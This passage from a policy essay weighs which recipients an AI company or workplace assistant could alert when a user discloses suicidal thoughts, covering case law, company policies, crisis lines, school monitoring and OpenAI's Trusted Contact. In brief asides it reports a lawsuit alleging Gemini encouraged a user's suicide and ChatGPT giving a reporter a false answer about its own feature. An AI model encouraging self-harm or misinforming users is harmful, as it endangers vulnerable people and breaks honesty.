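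The questions that would help most in a crisis are harder to classify. A clinician might ask Dana whether she has felt this way before, is being treated or takes medication. The EEOC lists questions about prescription drugs as disability-related. In the cases the Seventh Circuit compared with Messier's, the employers already knew or suspected that something was wrong when they asked. An assistant that has just read about suicidal thoughts is in a similar position.

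This could mean that Dana's first message is not confidential under the ADA but her answers to the assistant's follow-up questions are. This depends on whether the law treats the assistant's questions as her employer's, which no court appears to have decided. If it does, the employer also needs a lawful reason to ask them. A cautious company might tell its assistant not to ask, which would make the assistant worse at recognising danger.

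The ADA allows voluntary medical questions as part of an employee health programme and requires the employer to keep the answers confidential. A wellbeing chatbot offered through such a programme might therefore give Dana more legal protection than the assistant she uses to draft emails.

### The knowledge problem

Alerting HR may give Dana's employer a duty to help her, but it also gives the employer a motive to get rid of her. It gives other employers a motive to avoid learning that their own employees are in distress.

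Judges have noticed the second danger. In *Kozarov*, Kiefel and Keane warned against treating every complaint of overwork as a sign of mental illness, because employers might then try to avoid lawsuits by dismissing the people who complained. The judges in *Hatton* similarly thought that if the law required employers to question staff closely after sick leave, more people might lose their jobs or be demoted on health grounds. They also held that an employer does not have to dismiss a willing employee for her own good. Under that ruling Dana can choose to stay, but a nervous employer may still want her to leave.

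Discrimination law makes it risky for an employer to dismiss Dana for her illness. But an employer rarely has to give that as its reason, and Dana might struggle to prove that a "restructuring" two months later had anything to do with her message.

Employers' motive not to look for distress comes partly from rules that protect privacy. Kozarov hid from her managers that she was seeing a psychologist, and Kiefel and Keane thought that the managers had no duty to find out. That rule is good for employees who want to keep their treatment private, but it also means that an employer that makes no effort to learn about distress may be safer in court than one that looks for it and responds badly.

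Nobody seems to have measured how often these legal incentives affect what employers do. Many HR officers who read Dana's message would want to help her long before they thought about a lawsuit. The incentives may matter more earlier, when a company's lawyers advise on whether to scan conversations at all.

Letting Dana decide when her employer finds out could avoid the problem. If she wants the company to have a duty to act, her doctor could write that her manager's treatment is damaging her health and that she risks a breakdown unless something changes. Under *Hatton*, an employer that receives such a clear warning has to consider what it can do.

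### Does an unread flag count as knowledge?

Suppose software flags Dana's message but nobody opens the alert. No court appears to have ruled on whether her employer then "knows" that she is suicidal.

A company usually knows things through its people, so if nobody has read the alert, the employer can argue that it had no actual knowledge. But negligence also covers what an employer ought to have known. An employer that buys a self-harm classifier, appoints reviewers and then ignores the alerts has a weak excuse, because the system was meant to find messages like Dana's. The excuse is much stronger if the employer's assistant only stores her message, since few courts would expect an employer to read everything its employees type, and in Europe it might be unlawful to try.

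Software that searches for harassment or leaks could also flag her message by accident. A reviewer looking for insults might reasonably leave a low-priority alert until the end of the week. False alarms would also help the employer's defence, since a court might accept that reviewers with hundreds of mistaken flags could not read each one immediately.

Timing matters for causation as well. If Dana harmed herself an hour after writing the message, a reviewer who arrived at nine the next morning could not have prevented it. The employer's position would be far worse if no one had reviewed the alert for three weeks. It would also be worse if the company had told staff that someone monitored the assistant around the clock for crises, since an employee might then rely on help that was not coming.

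Courts could reduce employers' incentive not to scan messages by judging them on whether they responded reasonably to the alerts they received, without expecting them to catch every message. Employers that scan would still carry some legal risk that those that don't scan avoid.

### The therapist's duty after *Tarasoff*

Most discussion of whether AI companies should have to report dangerous users starts with a case about a therapist. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) summarises the facts. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They wanted him confined and notified the campus police, who released him after he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he later killed her.

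In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect that person. By Lior's count, 29 US states now impose a duty to warn or protect, 17 more permit therapists to warn, and four do neither. In California, a therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

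Under *Tarasoff*, a therapist has to break a patient's confidence because another person is in danger and may not know it. California courts have treated suicide differently because a suicidal patient already knows about the danger, and telling other people may drive her away from the person treating her. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), the parents of a young woman who had died by suicide argued that her psychiatrist should have warned them about the risk. A California appeals court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to self-harm, so the psychiatrist did not have to tell them. He still owed his patient competent care, which could include trying to prevent her suicide.

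Dana has not threatened anyone, so her message would not trigger a *Tarasoff* duty even if a therapist had received it. A therapist would have to assess her properly, help her make a plan to stay safe, and perhaps arrange emergency care if the danger became severe. Nothing in *Tarasoff* would lead the therapist to call her employer.

### Proposals for a similar duty on AI companies

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that AI companies should sometimes have a duty to protect or warn. Her main example is the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had suspended the shooter's account months earlier because of her conversations with ChatGPT, but decided they did not meet its threshold for telling the police.

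Lior bases the duty on what the company knew. OpenAI's software had flagged the conversations and staff had reviewed them, so the company had warning signs and a chance to act. She also argues that the duty would conflict less with confidentiality than it does for therapists, because AI companies promise less privacy. A negligence claim would also let courts consider whether the company responded reasonably to a warning without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

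She proposes a duty limited at first to conversations that automated systems have already flagged. She suggests that courts could extend it in cases of self-harm to require warning the authorities or designated family members, depending on the user's age and circumstances. Adults might name an emergency contact in advance.

*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious 2025 proposal by De Mello Barreto. Under it, any law making AI companies monitor and report misuse would limit what data they collect and what they use it for, and would require legal process and independent oversight.

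#### What the lawsuits allege

Plaintiffs are asking courts to hold AI companies responsible for failing to act on warnings. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that its systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened.

Lior discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, which a father filed in March 2026 after his son Jonathan died. The complaint alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini encouraged Jonathan to kill himself so that the two of them could be together. It also alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but that Google never restricted it. Even if this is true, a flag for "sensitive content" may not mean that anyone at Google realised he was suicidal. The suit relies on product liability and ordinary negligence, but Lior argues that the flags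 could also support a duty to protect him.

Yahoudai and Washington-Rothbaum (2026), in *When AI causes harm*, describe other suits alleging that developers failed to escalate warning signs. Both work for a law firm that offers to bring such cases, so they have reason to be optimistic about them. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, concludes more cautiously that courts still have to decide whether existing law is adequate.

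#### Objections

Lior raises several objections to her own proposal. Even trained therapists are bad at predicting violence, and a content reviewer who has never met the user is unlikely to do better. People often write violent things online without meaning them. With so many users, even a low error rate would lead the company to report many harmless people to the police or their families. *Tarasoff* also involved a named victim, while many alarming conversations do not identify anyone the company could warn.

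A broad duty could also encourage companies to watch users more closely and pass more information to governments. Or it could lead to less monitoring, because a company that is liable only for what it knows may prefer not to look. Employers face the same problem. Lior predicts that courts will reject wilful blindness when the danger is well established, but a company could cite privacy as a respectable reason for not monitoring.

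The objections have less force when a reviewer has read a credible threat against an identifiable person than when the user is a danger only to herself. *Bellah* suggests that even a psychiatrist may have no duty to warn a suicidal patient's family, so it would be odd to start with a stricter rule for a software company. But a psychiatrist can question the patient, adjust her treatment and see her again next week. An AI company with only a flag and a transcript can do much less for her itself, which is an argument for requiring it to involve someone who can do more.

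The law would then have to specify whom the AI company must warn. A personal account might have an emergency contact on file, but on a workplace account the company's customer is the employer. If a court ordered the company to warn "an appropriate third party" about Dana, the company might have contact details only for the person who administers her employer's account.

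## Police, crisis lines, families and chosen contacts as recipients

Outside the workplace, an AI company has four main options for involving another person: the police, a crisis line, a parent or school, or someone the user has chosen. None of them can fire Dana, but they differ in other ways that matter to a person in distress. The table compares them on the same three questions used for HR.

| Recipient | Owes duties to | Power over the user | May pass information to |
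|---|---|---|---|
| Police | The public and the courts | Can search, detain, arrest and use force | Prosecutors, courts, hospitals, other agencies |
| Crisis line | The caller, within the line's own rules | Little, but can send emergency services | Emergency services, sometimes researchers or business partners |
| Parent or school | The child, though a school also has duties to other pupils | Controls her home, phone, money or schooling | Relatives, doctors, social services, police |
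| Chosen contact | Usually nobody, in law | Depends on the relationship | Anyone |

### Police

Police officers can reach someone in danger quickly and break down a door if necessary. They can also detain her. In England, they may take a person who seems mentally ill from a public place to a "place of safety" for up to 24 hours. In Florida, they may take her against her will for a psychiatric examination that can last up to 72 hours.

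The police owe their duties mostly to the public. In *Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a woman had no constitutional right to make the police enforce a restraining order against her estranged husband, who had killed their three daughters.

Police records of suicide attempts can also reach border officials in another country. In 2013, US border officials turned away Ellen Richardson, a Toronto woman on her way to a cruise, citing a hospital stay for depression the year before. Ontario's privacy commissioner investigated and found that the Toronto police automatically entered suicide attempts in a national database that US border staff could search.

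A police visit can end in the death of the person it was meant to help. By the Washington Post's count, about one in five of the people US police shot dead between 2015 and 2024 showed signs of mental illness. Very few police contacts with distressed people end this way, but the risk is a reason to prefer a nurse where one is available. Many police forces would prefer that too. In 2023, English police leaders and the government agreed a policy called Right Care, Right Person, under which officers generally leave welfare calls to health services unless there is a crime or an immediate risk of death or serious harm.

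#### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, shot and killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025, and reviewers had considered whether she had broken the rules. The system flagged her conversations several times, and employees debated whether to tell the police, according to Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*.

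OpenAI banned the account but did not report it. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, explained in a letter to the Canadian government that reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning". After Van Rootselaar's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had got around the ban by using a second ChatGPT account.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its reporting criteria in the months before the letter. It no longer required a user to have discussed a target, a method and a time before it would consider a report, and it would have reported the account under the new rules. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, still asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year. He also met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and they reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts judge whether flagged conversations should go to the police,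 according to CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in California that September, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, could have prevented the shooting (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). OpenAI has separately gone to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

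Nobody can know whether a call would have worked. Officers might have visited, spoken to her family and looked for guns, or they might have noted the report and taken no further action, since by OpenAI's account it contained no imminent plan. But the ban alone warned nobody in Tumbler Ridge. The case is a strong argument for involving the police when a user threatens other people, but it is much less relevant to users like Dana, who have threatened nobody.

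#### The Florida arrest

In September 2026, Anthropic made the opposite decision about a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included 'Threats'*, summarised local coverage of the arrest report. Early on 26 September, the woman allegedly told Claude she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office. The following night she wrote that this was the last chance, she was done, and she had got a new gun that day.

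Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, and staff read them and alerted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home without incident. The charge, making written threats of violence, carries up to 15 years in prison. The sheriff said she told officers she used Claude like a diary. These details come from the police, and Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK published *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

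Anthropic may have prevented a shooting, but it may also have exposed someone to a felony charge for angry words that no person would otherwise have read. "I'm done" could also be a sign of despair, so a clinician would want to ask about suicide. Once the sheriff's office had the messages, a criminal case was likely, whatever she had meant by them.

#### When a report to the police is justified

Cheon and colleagues open their study with these two cases. They ask when an AI company is justified in "proactive referral", their term for passing a private conversation to the state without a request.

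Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In her account, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and passing it on in a way that breaks those norms violates their privacy. A patient expects her doctor to discuss her depression with a specialist but not with her landlord.

The theory describes any flow of information by five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions under which it moves. If any element changes, the new flow needs its own justification. Cheon and colleagues apply this to five stages: the conversation, detection, human review, referral, and later use by police and courts. On this view, Anthropic could have been right to warn the sheriff even if prosecutors would be wrong to punish the woman for the messages themselves. Some threat laws also require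 that another person received or could have seen the threat, so courts may have to decide whether text typed only to a chatbot qualifies.

The study starts from the principle that a company should use a conversation only to answer the user and must justify any other use. It then borrows exceptions from three bodies of US law that let people break a confidence to prevent harm: HIPAA, the emergency provisions for email and messaging providers, and California's rules for psychotherapists, including the duty that followed *Tarasoff*. The result is eight criteria. A referral that fails a "required" criterion is unjustified. A "presumptive" criterion allows narrow exceptions that the company has announced in advance, and a "recommended" criterion adds protection.

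The researchers then checked 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI.

| Criterion | Strength | What the companies disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limited referrals to this |
| Imminent harm | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limited referrals to this |
| Identifiable target | Presumptive | No company required one |
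| Human judgment based on facts, with the deciding factors published | Required | Only OpenAI described human review before referral; no company published the deciding factors |
| Suitable recipient, with only risks to others going to police | Recommended | Only OpenAI drew this line |
| Minimum necessary information | Required | Only Microsoft mentioned a limit |
| Separate control over using the conversation to punish the user | Recommended, for governments | Not part of the company review |
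| Notice to users | Required in advance, recommended afterwards | OpenAI gave the fullest advance notice; no company promised to tell users afterwards |

All three bodies of law require some form of imminence, but Cheon and colleagues require it only by default. A strict rule would miss someone who is buying weapons and scouting a building but has not mentioned a date. Their exception requires clear evidence of preparation, and a human must confirm that the person intends an attack and could realistically carry it out.

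OpenAI's good result depends on which of its documents takes precedence. In its safety notice of April 2026, OpenAI promises to make police reports only for an imminent and credible risk to others, but its privacy policy also allows it to share information with governments to protect rights and property. OpenAI has not said which prevails. Cheon and colleagues gave priority to the safety notice. If the privacy policy prevails instead, no company limits referrals to dangers to life. The three people who judged the documents also co-wrote the study. All three agreed on 41 of 48 judgments, but they followed the same guidelines, so their agreement shows consistency more than correctness. Staff may also act differently from what the public documents say.

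The criterion from Cheon and colleagues most relevant to Dana is that companies should report risks of self-harm to crisis support or emergency services that can reduce the danger, and not to law enforcement. Suicide is not a crime in most countries, and fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts. The rule is only a recommendation, because US health privacy law permits clinicians to tell the police about a suicidal patient. The other five companies' documents leave open whether they might tell the police about a suicidal user.

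#### Does OpenAI still keep self-harm cases from the police?

OpenAI probably still does not refer adults' self-harm cases to police, though in August 2025 it wrote only that it was "currently" not doing so. It does not appear to have withdrawn that statement. Cheon and colleagues treat it as still in force because OpenAI's April 2026 notice did not change it, but the notice did not repeat it either.

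Teenagers are an exception. Altman wrote in September 2025 that OpenAI would contact the authorities if a suicidal user under 18 faced imminent harm and the company could not reach the parents. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* described this more cautiously, as a process the company was still working out. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported that Altman also thought it might be "reasonable" to alert the authorities when minors express suicidal intent.

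OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't check whether any concerned suicide. But police reports about suicide do not appear to be routine. If 1.5 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, reporting one in a thousand would produce about 1,500 reports a week.

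An adult who confides in ChatGPT can therefore reasonably expect OpenAI not to call the police about suicidal thoughts alone. But OpenAI described this as its practice and did not promise to keep it. Different rules also apply if the user mentions harming someone else. If Dana wrote that she wanted to die and to kill her manager, OpenAI could refer her conversation to the police.

### Crisis lines

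A crisis line has the narrowest job of the four recipients, which is to help the person who contacts it. It has no say over her job, her home or her schooling. The main risk for a caller who wants privacy is that the counsellor will send someone to her home.

The 988 lifeline in the United States is a network of more than 200 local centres. The counsellor asks whether the caller is thinking of suicide, whether she has a plan and the means, and when she might act. Under the network's policy, a caller is at imminent risk if the counsellor believes the caller may soon do something that could kill her. The counsellor should then try to make her safer with her cooperation, for example by persuading her to give her pills to a neighbour or let a friend come over. Sending emergency services without her consent is a last resort.

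The counsellor usually can't see exactly where a mobile caller is, so she gives the phone number to the local 911 centre, which can ask the phone company for a location. The centre decides whom to send, and in many places it sends police officers, with or without an ambulance. So even if AI companies don't report suicidal users to the police, a user who calls the recommended hotline may still meet police officers.

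#### How often lines send help

The US government has said that fewer than 2% of 988 calls involve emergency services, including cases where the caller agreed. The lifeline receives several million calls, texts and chats a year, so even 1% would mean tens of thousands of dispatches.

Crisis lines send emergency services without the caller's cooperation much more often when the caller is in the greatest danger. In 2016, Madelyn Gould, a suicide researcher at Columbia University, and colleagues studied 491 calls from people at imminent risk. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in about three quarters of the calls and sent emergency services without cooperation in about a quarter.

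Trans Lifeline, a peer support line in the US and Canada, does not call emergency services without the caller's consent, because many of its callers fear the police. A caller who has already taken an overdose and refuses help might die under that policy. Crisis Text Line, a US charity that answers text messages, says it sends help without consent in roughly 1% of conversations.

In Britain, Samaritans has traditionally respected a caller's right to make her own decisions, even about ending her life. Its volunteers can't see her phone number. They will call an ambulance if she asks, and may act without consent in limited circumstances, for instance when she can no longer make decisions or when a child is at risk. Shout, a text service, is closer to the American model and may contact the emergency services if it believes someone's life is in immediate danger. Comparable British figures on how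 often this happens are hard to find.

An assistant that refers Dana to 988 shouldn't call the line "completely confidential". She has mentioned no plan, so the counsellor would most likely just talk with her. But if she said that she had tablets in front of her and meant to take them, the counsellor might contact emergency services.

#### Do crisis lines help?

The evidence on ordinary calls is fairly encouraging. In a 2007 study, Gould and colleagues assessed 1,085 suicidal callers at the start and end of their calls and found them less suicidal by the end. The researchers reached 380 of them again within a few weeks, and about 12% said, without being specifically asked, that the call had kept them from harming or killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, and the callers who could not be reached may have done worse.

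Follow-up may matter as much as the first call. In a later study of 550 people who received follow-up calls from lifeline centres after a crisis, about 80% said the calls had helped stop them from killing themselves. That figure may be too high, because people who agree to research interviews are more likely than others to be grateful.

Much less is known about callers who receive a visit they did not want. The best evidence on forced treatment comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy (2025) compared people whose cases went, largely by chance, to doctors who were more or less inclined to hospitalise. Among people whom some doctors would hospitalise and others would not, involuntary hospitalisation roughly doubled the risk of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months. The researchers suspect that lost work and housing explain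 part of the harm.

This result doesn't apply to patients whom every doctor would admit, and it doesn't report separately on people who reached the hospital through a crisis line. But it weakens the assumption that sending help against a caller's wishes is always the safe choice. The case for sending an ambulance is still overwhelming when the caller has already taken an overdose.

#### Crisis Text Line and Loris

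A crisis line can have conflicts of interest even if it is a charity. In 2018, Crisis Text Line created Loris, a company that sold software to help customer service staff handle difficult conversations. The charity owned part of Loris, gave it data from crisis conversations after removing personal details, and expected a share of its revenue. Nancy Lublin was chief executive of both organisations for more than a year.

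Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022. Crisis Text Line argued that the data were anonymous, that users had agreed to its terms of service and that the income would support a free service. Critics replied that someone thinking of suicide does not read some 50 paragraphs of linked terms, and that anonymous data can sometimes be traced to a person. Brendan Carr, a member of the US communications regulator, called on the charity to stop. Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. danah boyd, a technology researcher on the charity's board, wrote that she had been wrong to support the decision.

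In Thompson's terms, money for the charity was a legitimate secondary interest. No evidence emerged that Loris had identified anyone or that a counsellor had treated a texter worse. But the arrangement gave the charity a financial reason to keep and share messages from people in distress.

The conflict was also different from the one in HR. An HR officer has a reason to act against Dana in particular, while Crisis Text Line had a reason to use everyone's messages in bulk. That bulk use invades Dana's privacy, but it wouldn't make her lose her job. Sharing data for research is a milder form of the same problem. In 2023 the Observer reported that Shout had let outside researchers use anonymised messages, although its website had once promised never to share individual conversations.

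### Parents and schools

Unlike a hotline, a parent can lock up the medicines and the family's gun, sleep in the next room and take the child to a doctor in the morning. This is the best argument for alerting parents, and it applies even if the child objects.

#### Alerts from AI companies

OpenAI and Meta would both rather send some false alarms than miss a child in danger. OpenAI told parents that it might alert them when there was no real danger, but thought this better than staying silent. It alerts linked parents unless they have opted out. In July 2026, Meta announced alerts for parents. In material that Cheon and colleagues reproduce, the company wrote that if a teenager's intent is ambiguous, it will "err on the side of caution" and tell the parent. It also planned to have people check every flagged chat before sending an alert, at least while it improves its detection.

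In practice, ChatGPT has erred the other way, by failing to send alerts. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes the October tests in which new accounts produced no alerts. That month the child safety group Common Sense Media judged ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding failures in five areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). A company can announce a cautious policy and still miss most cases if its detector rarely triggers an alert.

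According to OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, parents can't read their teenager's chats. This gives some protection to a teenager who has also written about her sexuality or a friend's secrets, but a worried parent may have few ways to find out what is wrong besides questioning her.

#### When a parent is the cause

A teenager might tell ChatGPT that she wants to die because her stepfather hits her. If he manages the linked account, the alert would go to him. He would learn that she had been talking about her distress, and he controls her phone and access to her bedroom. Her position would be like Dana's if an assistant alerts Dana's manager, but she can't leave home the way Dana could leave her job.

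Such cases are common. In US government statistics on confirmed child abuse and neglect, about three quarters of perpetrators are parents. Rejection can be dangerous even without violence. In a 2023 survey by the Trevor Project, an American suicide prevention charity, only 38% of LGBTQ young people said their home accepted their identity.

Clinicians have more discretion here, because US health privacy law lets them withhold a child's information from a parent they reasonably believe may be abusing or endangering the child. An AI company could do something similar, since its reviewers read flagged conversations before alerting anyone and might notice who the child is afraid of. But OpenAI's example of when it might contact emergency services was when it could not reach a parent, not when the parent was dangerous.

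Most parents of suicidal teenagers want to help, and many don't know that anything is wrong. A rule against ever alerting parents would deny those teenagers their parents' help in order to protect the smaller number whose homes are dangerous. It would make more sense to let a teenager link another trusted adult, such as an aunt or grandmother. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring this, with parents' oversight, though an abusive parent could use that oversight to block the choice.

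#### School monitoring software

Schools have used alerts on a larger scale. Companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian scan what pupils write and search for on school accounts and devices, and alert staff to signs of suicide or violence. Schools have a legal reason to want this information. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors who had been warned of a pupil's suicidal intent had a duty to try to prevent the suicide, and that this could include telling a parent. Nicole Eisel, 13, had told friends she intended to kill herself. When two counsellors heard about this and questioned her, she denied it, and they did not tell her father before she died.

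Gaggle bases its claim to have saved thousands of lives on its own count of serious alerts. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, interviewed school staff and others in 2023 and heard several accounts of staff reaching a pupil in time because of an alert, but they found almost no research on whether the software reduces suicide overall. A child who gets help after an alert might have got it anyway, and schools seldom learn about pupils who stopped writing things down.

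The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle flagged more than 1,200 incidents in ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged nearly two thirds of them to be nothing of concern. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary psychiatric examinations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may have been close to death and others may have spent a frightening night in hospital unnecessarily, but the totals don't show how many were in each group.

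Monitoring can also reveal a pupil's sexuality to others, even when the school means to keep it private. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, surveyed teachers and students in 2022, and 29% of LGBTQ students said that monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. In 2025, the Seattle Times and the Associated Press obtained thousands of flagged documents written by pupils in a school district in Vancouver, Washington, which had mistakenly released them without removing names in reply to a records request. Some of the pupils had written about being gay or transgender.

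Police become involved partly because children write at night, when school staff are asleep. In the same 2022 survey, 44% of teachers at schools with monitoring knew of at least one pupil whom police had contacted because of it. The figure does not measure how often an alert leads to a visit, since one case in a large school is enough for every teacher there to say yes. The New York Times reported that police in Connecticut woke a family because the software had flagged a poem their 17-year-old daughter had written years earlier.

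The software can also pick up what pupils type into chatbots. In DeLand, Florida, in 2025, a 13-year-old used a school device to ask ChatGPT how to kill his friend in the middle of class. Gaggle alerted the school's police officer, and deputies arrested the boy, who said he had been joking. People at the AI company and at the school may both be watching a child's conversation, with different ideas about whom to call.

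### Chosen contacts

Letting the user choose avoids much of this, because she knows who in her life is kind and who is dangerous. Trusted Contact is the most developed version. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The user names one adult in her ChatGPT settings, such as a friend, relative or carer.
2. That person receives an invitation that explains the role and has a week to accept. If they decline, she can ask someone else.
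3. If automated systems later detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT warns her that OpenAI may notify her contact. It also encourages her to get in touch first and suggests how to begin.
4. A small team of trained staff reviews the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
5. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or in the app.

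The message tells the contact that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and encourages them to check in, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend*. The contact can open further details, which show that the user discussed suicide but not what the user wrote. The message also links to advice on how to have the conversation. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

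The warning in the third step is the best part of the design. A user who learns that OpenAI is about to contact her sister may phone her sister first and explain things in her own words. The warning could also make her close the app and stop talking to anyone. OpenAI has published no figures on which happens more often.

OpenAI's review team is reportedly overstretched and may find it hard to keep to the hour in the fourth step. An hour is also a long time for someone who has already started to hurt herself, and ChatGPT still directs such users to emergency services.

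#### Finding the setting

Trusted Contact helps only people who have switched it on. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that four months after the launch, Rhitu Chatterjee, a reporter who used ChatGPT, had never seen the feature mentioned, and neither had her editor or several other users. When a colleague opened a new account, nothing during the sign-up mentioned it. She asked about it by voice, and ChatGPT told her she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself when Chatterjee insisted.

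OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers. Holly Wilcox thought OpenAI should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency, just as a doctor's receptionist asks every patient for an emergency contact.

Inviting users to choose a contact is likely to be less effective during a crisis than beforehand. Ursula Whiteside found the steps simple but thought she might have struggled with them if very upset. People in her organisation's peer support groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts, liked the idea of choosing someone in advance while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less sure this would work for people who have never told anyone about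 their suicidal thoughts. They often believe they are a burden on others, and a chatbot may not be able to talk them out of it. A clinician can also help a patient work out whom to call.

Research on a more demanding programme suggests this help is worth having. Cheryl King and colleagues asked teenagers in hospital with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt to name several caring adults. Parents approved the choices, and staff trained the adults and phoned them every week for three months. In 2019 the researchers reported that, 11 to 14 years later, 2 of the teenagers in the programme had died, compared with 13 in a similarly sized comparison group. The numbers are small, and not all of the deaths were suicides. The adults also received far more preparation than a link to an advice page provides, so Trusted Contact may help much less.

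#### When the choice is wrong

A controlling partner could insist that a user name him as her contact. He might present it as a sign of trust and check her settings to make sure she hasn't removed him. If he received an alert, he would learn that she had discussed suicide with someone other than him. He could then watch her more closely, or later use the alert in a custody dispute as evidence that she was an unfit mother. OpenAI invites the contact to accept the role, but his acceptance doesn't show whether the user agreed freely. A reviewer might spot the problem if she has written about him, but many people in such relationships don't describe them as abusive.

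An honest choice can also go out of date. A user may name her husband in May, separate from him in September and forget the setting exists because nothing has reminded her of it. People forget to update such choices even when money is at stake. In *Egelhoff v. Egelhoff* (2001), a US Supreme Court case, a man's former wife was still named on his life insurance from work when he died two months after their divorce.

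OpenAI lets users change their contact at any time, and its warning before an alert gives them a late chance to notice that the contact is the wrong person. But someone in crisis may not think to make the change, and it is unclear whether removing the contact at that point would stop an alert already under review. ChatGPT could ask the user whether the contact is still the right person to tell.

Giving the user no choice over who is alerted causes a more obvious problem. In October 2014, Samaritans launched Radar, an app that scanned the public posts of everyone a subscriber followed on Twitter and emailed the subscriber when a post suggested that its writer was suicidal. The people it scanned had not agreed to this and were not notified. Critics pointed out that a stalker could sign up as easily as a friend and learn when his target was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended the app after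 nine days. Unlike Radar, Trusted Contact at least lets the person in distress choose who hears about her.

Dana might name her sister as a trusted contact on a personal ChatGPT account, but her employer's assistant may not have a similar option. She might also have nobody to name. People who are estranged from their families, new to a city or convinced that they are a burden are among those who most need a trusted contact and are least likely to have one. A crisis line may be the only recipient available to them at night.

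## How the choice of recipient affects disclosure and follow-through

Dana typed her message without knowing who might read it. If she had read a notice above the text box saying that HR would see any mention of suicide, she might not have sent it. The deterrence effect is the loss of disclosures because people fear who will receive them. Through this effect, the choice of recipient can harm people who never trigger a hand-off.

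People may also tell only part of the truth. In *I just held it to myself*, an interview study of people who had suicidal thoughts around the time of a pregnancy, one participant told a therapist about the thoughts but not the plan, for fear of ending up in hospital. A therapist who doesn't know about the plan may judge the danger to be much lower than it is.

### Fear and shame

Stigma also keeps people from disclosing suicidal thoughts. Someone who is ashamed of them may hide them from everyone, including a kind stranger with no power over her, so a different recipient would do little for her. But someone who fears losing her job might talk freely to anyone who can't tell her employer.

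Most people who hide suicidal thoughts probably feel both shame and fear of the consequences, but fear can be the larger part. In *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018), 66 psychotherapy clients explained why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapist. Seventy per cent cited a practical consequence outside therapy, most often involuntary hospitalisation, which they thought could follow if they disclosed even mild thoughts. Shame and embarrassment came second. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalisation were reduced or controlled. The study may understate shame, because people who have chosen to see a therapist may feel less of it than people who avoid therapy altogether, and because fear of hospital may be easier to admit.

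For *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* (2019), Richards and colleagues searched a Washington State health system's records for patients who had reported no thoughts of self-harm on a questionnaire and then attempted suicide within 60 days. They found 42 and interviewed 26. Some had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or losing control over what happened next. One man had pictured handcuffs and sirens, and didn't know whether the therapist would call his wife.

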